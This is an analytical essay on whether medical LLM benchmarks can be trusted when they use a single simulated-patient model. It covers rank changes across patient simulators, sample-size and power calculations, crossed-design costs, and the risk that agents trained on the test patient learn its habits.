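Benchmark papers often justify their simulated patient with realism ratings. *GPAgentBench-2K*, for example, tests 16 LLMs with GPT-4o-mini as the only patient and supports that choice with a physician audit that included factual consistency and realism. Such ratings can reveal a patient that talks like a textbook or contradicts its record, but they are much less useful for predicting whether scores will hold with real patients.

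Raters can miss easily measured differences between simulated patients and real people. In *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?* (2026), participants who tried to identify the replies of 44 patients played by GPT-4o did worse than chance. Yet an analysis of more than 2,000 conversation turns found that GPT-4o's language was more formal and less emotionally varied than people's. In KlinikeBench, clinicians rated the simulated patient as slightly more human-like than conversations adapted from real records.

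Raters also score a whole conversation, even though a diagnosis can depend on one reply. In the earlier blood clot example, both answers about travel sound natural, so a rater would give the two simulated patients almost the same score.

Being human-like involves several qualities, and no model in the study by Hosseinpourkhoshkbari and colleagues was the most human-like on every measure. The people acting as patients used about 13 words per turn. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash came closest, with 12 and 13, while Claude Haiku 4.5 used 36 and Mixtral-8x7B used 90. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was among the closest in meaning and repeated words about as often as people did, but its replies were too long.

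The researchers asked each model the clinician's questions from the original recordings, whatever the model had just answered. This makes the replies easy to compare, but it leaves out how a different answer changes the next question, which is the effect that matters most in a diagnostic test. The researchers caution that resemblance to human-acted patients isn't evidence of clinical correctness. The same caution applies to Liu and colleagues' comparison of simulated patients with physicians playing patients.

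Zhou and colleagues' customer service data allow a rough test of whether simulators that behave more like people give more accurate scores. For 16 simulator models, they report four measures of how closely the model's behaviour matched people's, along with the average error in the agent's success rate. The five models that behaved least like people had larger errors than all the others except GPT-5.1, so very unnatural behaviour is a sign that the scores may be inaccurate. Among the other eleven, models that behaved more like people did not tend to have smaller errors. GPT-5.1 behaved more like people than any model except DeepSeek-V3.1, but the agent's success rate with it was off by 17 points. With GPT-4o, whose style was much less like a person's, the error was 10 points, only slightly more than the difference between two groups of people.

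## What should a benchmark show before its ranking is trusted?

A ranking of doctor agents is trustworthy if changing the patient model alters it no more than rerunning the test with the same model does, and if the test has enough cases to detect a real change. None of the eight benchmarks below meets that standard. Most tested every agent with one patient model and checked whether that simulated patient was believable or accurate, which does little to predict how the agents would rank with a different patient model.

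### What benchmarks did in 2026

Three large benchmarks each used a single patient model. *PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as assistants that book appointments, renew prescriptions and judge how urgent a problem is. *TeleMedBench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 families of models on online consultations that end with a care plan and a clinical note. *MedDialogRubrics* (Gong, Fang and colleagues, 2026) scored four models on whether they asked the questions experts consider essential. The table adds five benchmarks from earlier sections.

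| Benchmark | Patient model | How the researchers checked the patient | Patient swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PatientAgentBench* | A Claude model | Clinicians rated the realism of conversations (4.78 out of 5) and patient profiles (4.91) | None reported |
| *TeleMedBench* | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Three LLM judges compared replies with the case record and found 97.9% to 99.5% accurate | None |
| *MedDialogRubrics* | DeepSeek-V3 | Hallucination rate, which fell from 0.129 to 0.049 as the team added safeguards | None reported |
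| GPAgentBench-2K | GPT-4o-mini | Physicians audited 32 conversations | None |
| MedDialBench | Claude Opus 4.5 | Four candidate models acted out a difficult patient | None |
| *DIPSY* | GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Three psychologists rated 46 conversations | Five agents, but the judge changed too |
| MedRoundsQA | DeepSeek-Chat | Three candidate models took a record-grounding test | One agent |
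| KlinikeBench | GPT-5.4-mini | Thirty clinicians rated realism | Eight agents, without a rerun |

Five of these eight benchmarks give results for only one patient model, and the other three don't isolate the patient model's effect on the ranking. The eight aren't a random sample of the year's benchmarks.

Some checks also depend on the model being checked. Gemini 3.8 Flash played TeleMedBench's patient, and the patient's highest accuracy score came from Gemini judging its own replies. The same model was also tested as a doctor agent. In MedDialogRubrics, DeepSeek-V3 played the patient and graded the doctor agents' questions, and one of the four agents was DeepSeek-R1.

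*DIPSY* comes closest to ranking doctor models with two different patient simulators. Five doctor models interviewed 345 simulated psychiatric patients, once with GPT-5.6 Terra as both patient and judge and once with Gemini 3.1 Pro in both roles.

| Doctor model | Accuracy, GPT patient | Accuracy, Gemini patient | Turns, GPT patient | Turns, Gemini patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75.9% | 77.4% | 8.4 | 6.9 |
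| GPT-5.4 | 73.9% | 69.6% | 15.1 | 10.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 71.1% | 73.6% | 7.3 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3 235B | 46.1% | 50.9% | 11.5 | 10.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41.5% | 45.8% | 19.4 | 18.9 |

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.8 Flash swap second and third place. GPT-5.4 goes from 2.8 points ahead of Gemini to 4.1 points behind, a change of about 7 points with a standard error of roughly 3.4 by Wang's rule of thumb. The change is borderline statistically significant, and the new judge could have caused some of it.

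The number of turns is more revealing because the judge has no influence on it. With the Gemini patient, GPT-5.4's interviews were 4.5 turns shorter on average, while the other models' were 0.5 to 1.5 turns shorter. Chance can't plausibly explain a drop of 4.5 turns in 345 interviews capped at 20 turns. Unless something else changed between the runs, the patient model affected how GPT-5.4 conducts an interview much more than it did the other models. *DIPSY*'s design can't show whether this is also why GPT-5.4 lost second place.

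### One patient or several?

Gong and colleagues argue that a simulated patient should be realistic but also deterministic, so that comparisons between doctor models are fair. On that view, a benchmark should choose the patient model that follows its script best and keep using it, so that every agent gets the same patient and scores stay comparable over time. Adding other patient models could even make the test worse if one of them fails to follow its script, as GPT-5.1 mostly did in the MedDialBench pilot.

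The argument against using one fixed patient simulator is that its effect on the results is hidden, and adding cases doesn't remove it. In TeleMedBench, Zhu and colleagues used one simulator to make doctor agents easier to compare, but they warn that its style, or an affinity between models of the same family, may have influenced the results. They recommend that future evaluations use several simulators.

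I think the fairness argument against adding simulated patients is weaker than it looks, since it only rules out giving different patients to different agents. Having every agent meet every patient is just as fair, and it also shows whether the differences between agents depend on the patient. The remaining objections are the cost and quality of the additional patients, and screening the patients first resolves the question of quality.

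A benchmark can also combine the two approaches. It can use one default patient for the leaderboard and, with each major release, run a panel of patients to measure how much the ranking depends on the default. New agents then need to run only with the default patient.

Suppose the panel shows that the interaction typically adds or subtracts 3 points for each pairing of agent and patient. One agent's lead over another includes two such effects, so its typical error is 3 × √2, or 4.2 points. About one time in twenty, the choice of patient alone would move a lead by more than 8 points. The leaderboard could display this 8-point margin next to the scores so that readers know not to rely on a 4-point lead. The benchmark's maintainers would need to repeat the panel when agents from new model families join, because those agents' interactions with the patients may be larger.

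### A protocol

1. Screen the candidate patient models. Give them the same prompt and case sheets, and check their replies for accuracy, oversharing, invented facts and scripted behaviour. Set the pass mark before any doctor agent takes the test, so that nobody can choose the patient that favours a particular agent.
2. Choose at least three models that pass, from different developers. If only two patients disagree, nobody can tell which one is unusual. Ideally, one comes from a developer with no doctor agent in the test.
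3. Run every doctor agent with every patient on the same cases, with the same prompt, judge and turn limit. Mix the order of the runs. In KlinikeBench and ClinicalMC, the default run looked different from all the others, possibly because something besides the patient changed after it.
4. Rerun at least one patient unchanged, with all the agents.
5. Estimate the interaction. A statistical model with separate terms for agent, patient, case and agent-patient pairing can do this from the individual conversations, using the rerun to measure the noise.
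6. Report the rank correlation for all agents and for the leaders alone. For each pair of agents, give the lead with each patient and a bootstrap interval for how much it changes.
7. Group agents into tiers where the data can't separate them.
8. Pin the exact version of every model, and publish the prompts, settings, dates and conversations. An open-weight patient is easier to preserve, because a company can withdraw or alter a model that it hosts.
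9. Have people play the patient in a subset of the cases, with agents from different tiers.

TeleMedBench shows why reruns matter even when the simulator model stays the same. In its main text-only results, GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort passed 22.4% of cases in a single run, while Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort averaged 21.1% over three runs. When Zhu and colleagues ran Astra three more times with the same simulated patient and cases, it also averaged 21.1%, and its 1.3-point lead disappeared.

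The intervals in step 6 cover the 28 pairs formed by eight agents, so one or two pairs will probably appear to change at the usual 5% level even if changing the simulator model has no effect. The benchmark should compare the number of significant changes with the number found between two runs with the same simulator model. It should also report how many conversations end without a diagnosis, because a long-winded patient could cause some agents to run out of turns.

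PatientAgentBench is a useful example of ranking by tiers. Vatanparvar and colleagues sort ten models into three groups, with clear gaps between the groups. Within the top group, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 4.25 out of 5, GPT-5.5 4.22, Claude Sonnet 5 4.20 and GPT-5.4 4.16. Neighbouring models have overlapping 95% intervals, but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 don't. Tiers can't fully show this pattern, so a benchmark should also publish the pairwise comparisons.

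Those intervals are only about 0.04 points wide because each model had 1,200 conversations. They account for random variation in the scenarios and conversations, but not for the choice of patient model. Intervals meant to apply to other patient models have to include the interaction from step 5.

### How many cases does a comparison need?

The usual target is 80% power at the 5% level. This means that if the agents really do differ by a given amount, the test has an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. When each agent gets its own set of cases and both succeed at a rate of about p, the number of cases per agent is roughly:

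cases = 7.85 × 2 × p × (1 − p) / gap²

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from the 80% power. For agents near 30% and a gap of 5 percentage points, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.42 / 0.0025, or about 1,300 cases for each agent.

By Wang's rule of thumb, pairing halves this number:

| True gap | Separate cases for each agent | Same cases for both agents |
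|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 330 | 165 |
| 5 points | 1,300 | 660 |
| 2 points | 8,200 | 4,100 |

A pilot can give a better estimate than the rule of thumb by measuring the share of cases that only one of the two agents solves. The number of paired cases needed is 7.85 × (that share − gap²) / gap². Detecting a 5-point gap takes about 460 cases if the share is 15% and about 930 if it is 30%.

Many published tests have too few cases to reliably detect differences of the size they report. Liu, Carrero and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks*, ran Llama 4 on AgentClinic's exam cases, alone and inside OpenManus, a system that adds planning and tools. The model alone scored 51.4% (95% interval 44.7% to 58.1%), and the best version of OpenManus scored 60.3% (53.6% to 66.6%). With a little over 210 cases, the difference of almost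 9 points was not statistically significant. To detect a true difference of that size with 80% power, they would have needed about 490 cases per system if each system had its own cases, or about 245 if both were tested on the same ones.

Detecting a change in one agent's lead over another when the simulated patient changes is harder than detecting the lead itself, because the lead measured with each patient contains noise. If the noise in the two measurements is independent, detecting a 10-point change takes about 330 cases with each patient, and a 5-point change about 1,300. These counts are probably somewhat too high, since an agent that does well on a case with one patient may also do well on it with the other. KlinikeBench used 50 tasks per agent-patient pairing. At success rates near 30%, a test of that size can reliably detect a change in the lead between two agents only if it is about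 26 points or more. An estimate of the typical interaction across all 88 pairings is more precise, but it can't show which agents changed places.

### What does a crossed design cost?

Testing eight doctor agents with three patient simulators on 330 cases takes 8 × 3 × 330 = 7,920 conversations. Rerunning one simulator adds 2,640, for a total of 10,560.

The number of tokens (words or parts of words) a test uses depends mostly on the agents. In the AgentClinic test by Liu and colleagues, Llama 4 used about 14,600 tokens per case, and the best OpenManus version used about 169,000. At those rates, 10,560 conversations would use about 154 million tokens with plain models and 1.8 billion with agent systems.

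That is a lot of conversations for a small research group, but large benchmarks already run this many. PatientAgentBench ran 12,000, testing ten models on 1,200 scenarios. With the same number of conversations, a benchmark could test ten models on 300 cases, using three patient simulators and rerunning one of them.

The size of the interaction determines whether that is a better use of the conversations. In one example, two agents each succeed about 30% of the time, the interaction is typically 3 points per pairing, and the aim is to estimate one agent's average lead over the other across many possible patients.

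| Design | Error from cases and reruns | Error from the choice of patients | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One patient, 1,200 cases | 1.3 points | 4.2 points | 4.4 points |
| Three patients, 300 cases | up to 2.6 points | 2.4 points | up to 3.6 points |

The independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. With these figures, the crossed design is more accurate despite having only a quarter of the cases. If the interaction is only 1 point, the single-patient design is probably better, with a total error of 1.9 points against up to 2.8 for the crossed design. The two are equally accurate at an interaction of 2 points or a little less. KlinikeBench couldn't rule out an interaction of 2 or 3 points, so nobody yet knows which design is more accurate for medical benchmarks. A single large panel study would help other teams decide how to spend their budgets.

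A benchmark can need fewer conversations if it works in two stages. It first runs all the agents with all the patients on about 165 cases, which is enough to separate the tiers. It then runs only the leading agents on several hundred new cases. The cases need to be new because some of the leaders will have reached the top partly by luck, and reusing their old results would carry that luck into the final ranking.

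The check with people will usually be smaller. If actors play the patients in 50 cases for each of two agents, the comparison can reliably detect a gap of about 18 points. That could confirm that a top-tier agent beats a bottom-tier one, but it could not show which agent ranks first. Detecting a 10-point gap would take about 165 cases with each agent, or 330 conversations in all.

### When an agent trains on the patient that tests it

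Training adds another risk, because an agent that practises with a simulated patient can learn that patient's habits. In *ResidencyRL*, the agent, patient and judge are all Gemini models. Liévin and colleagues generated 57,000 practice cases and trained the agent to favour behaviour that the judge scored highly.

Some of what such an agent learns should help with any patient. In the case of the woman with swollen lips, the script told the patient to reveal which blood pressure pill she took only if the doctor asked for its exact name or class. Asking for exact names is good practice with real patients too. But this patient answered only the first of several questions in a message. Real people may answer the last question, or all of them, so an agent that adapts closely to this rule could gain more in the simulation than in a clinic. It could also learn wording that happens to make one model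 disclose more, which would be useless with other models or real patients.

New cases don't solve this problem if the same model still plays the patient under the same rules. Liévin and colleagues also ran a blinded comparison, in which clinicians preferred the trained agent to the original model in 87.6% of 97 cases. This is good evidence that the agent hadn't merely learned to score well with the Gemini judge. However, clinicians can't tell from reading a conversation how the agent would have done with a less familiar patient.

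Both the original and the trained agent should be tested with a held-out patient, one that wasn't used to train the agent or choose its final version. Suppose training raises the score from 60% to 70% with the practice patient, and from 58% to 64% with the held-out one. The gains are 10 and 6 points, so about 4 points of the improvement depend on the familiar patient. Testing only the trained agent with the held-out patient would show a drop from 70% to 64%, which overstates this dependence because the original agent also scores 2 points lower with that patient. ProMed tested its trained agent with several new patients but didn't report this comparison of gains.

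The held-out patient should run on a model from another developer. A second held-out patient should also have a different prompt, because a new model that follows the old prompt will still answer only the first question. AgentClinic partly serves this purpose for *ResidencyRL* because it has its own patient prompt, but Liévin and colleagues describe the trained agent's gains on it only as directional.

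Publishing the simulated patient's prompt and using a fixed version of an open model makes a leaderboard's test reproducible, but it also lets any developer train an agent on that exact patient. An agent trained this way may outrank a better one that wasn't. A benchmark can limit this by keeping one of its simulated patients private and checking whether any agent's lead shrinks sharply when tested on that patient.
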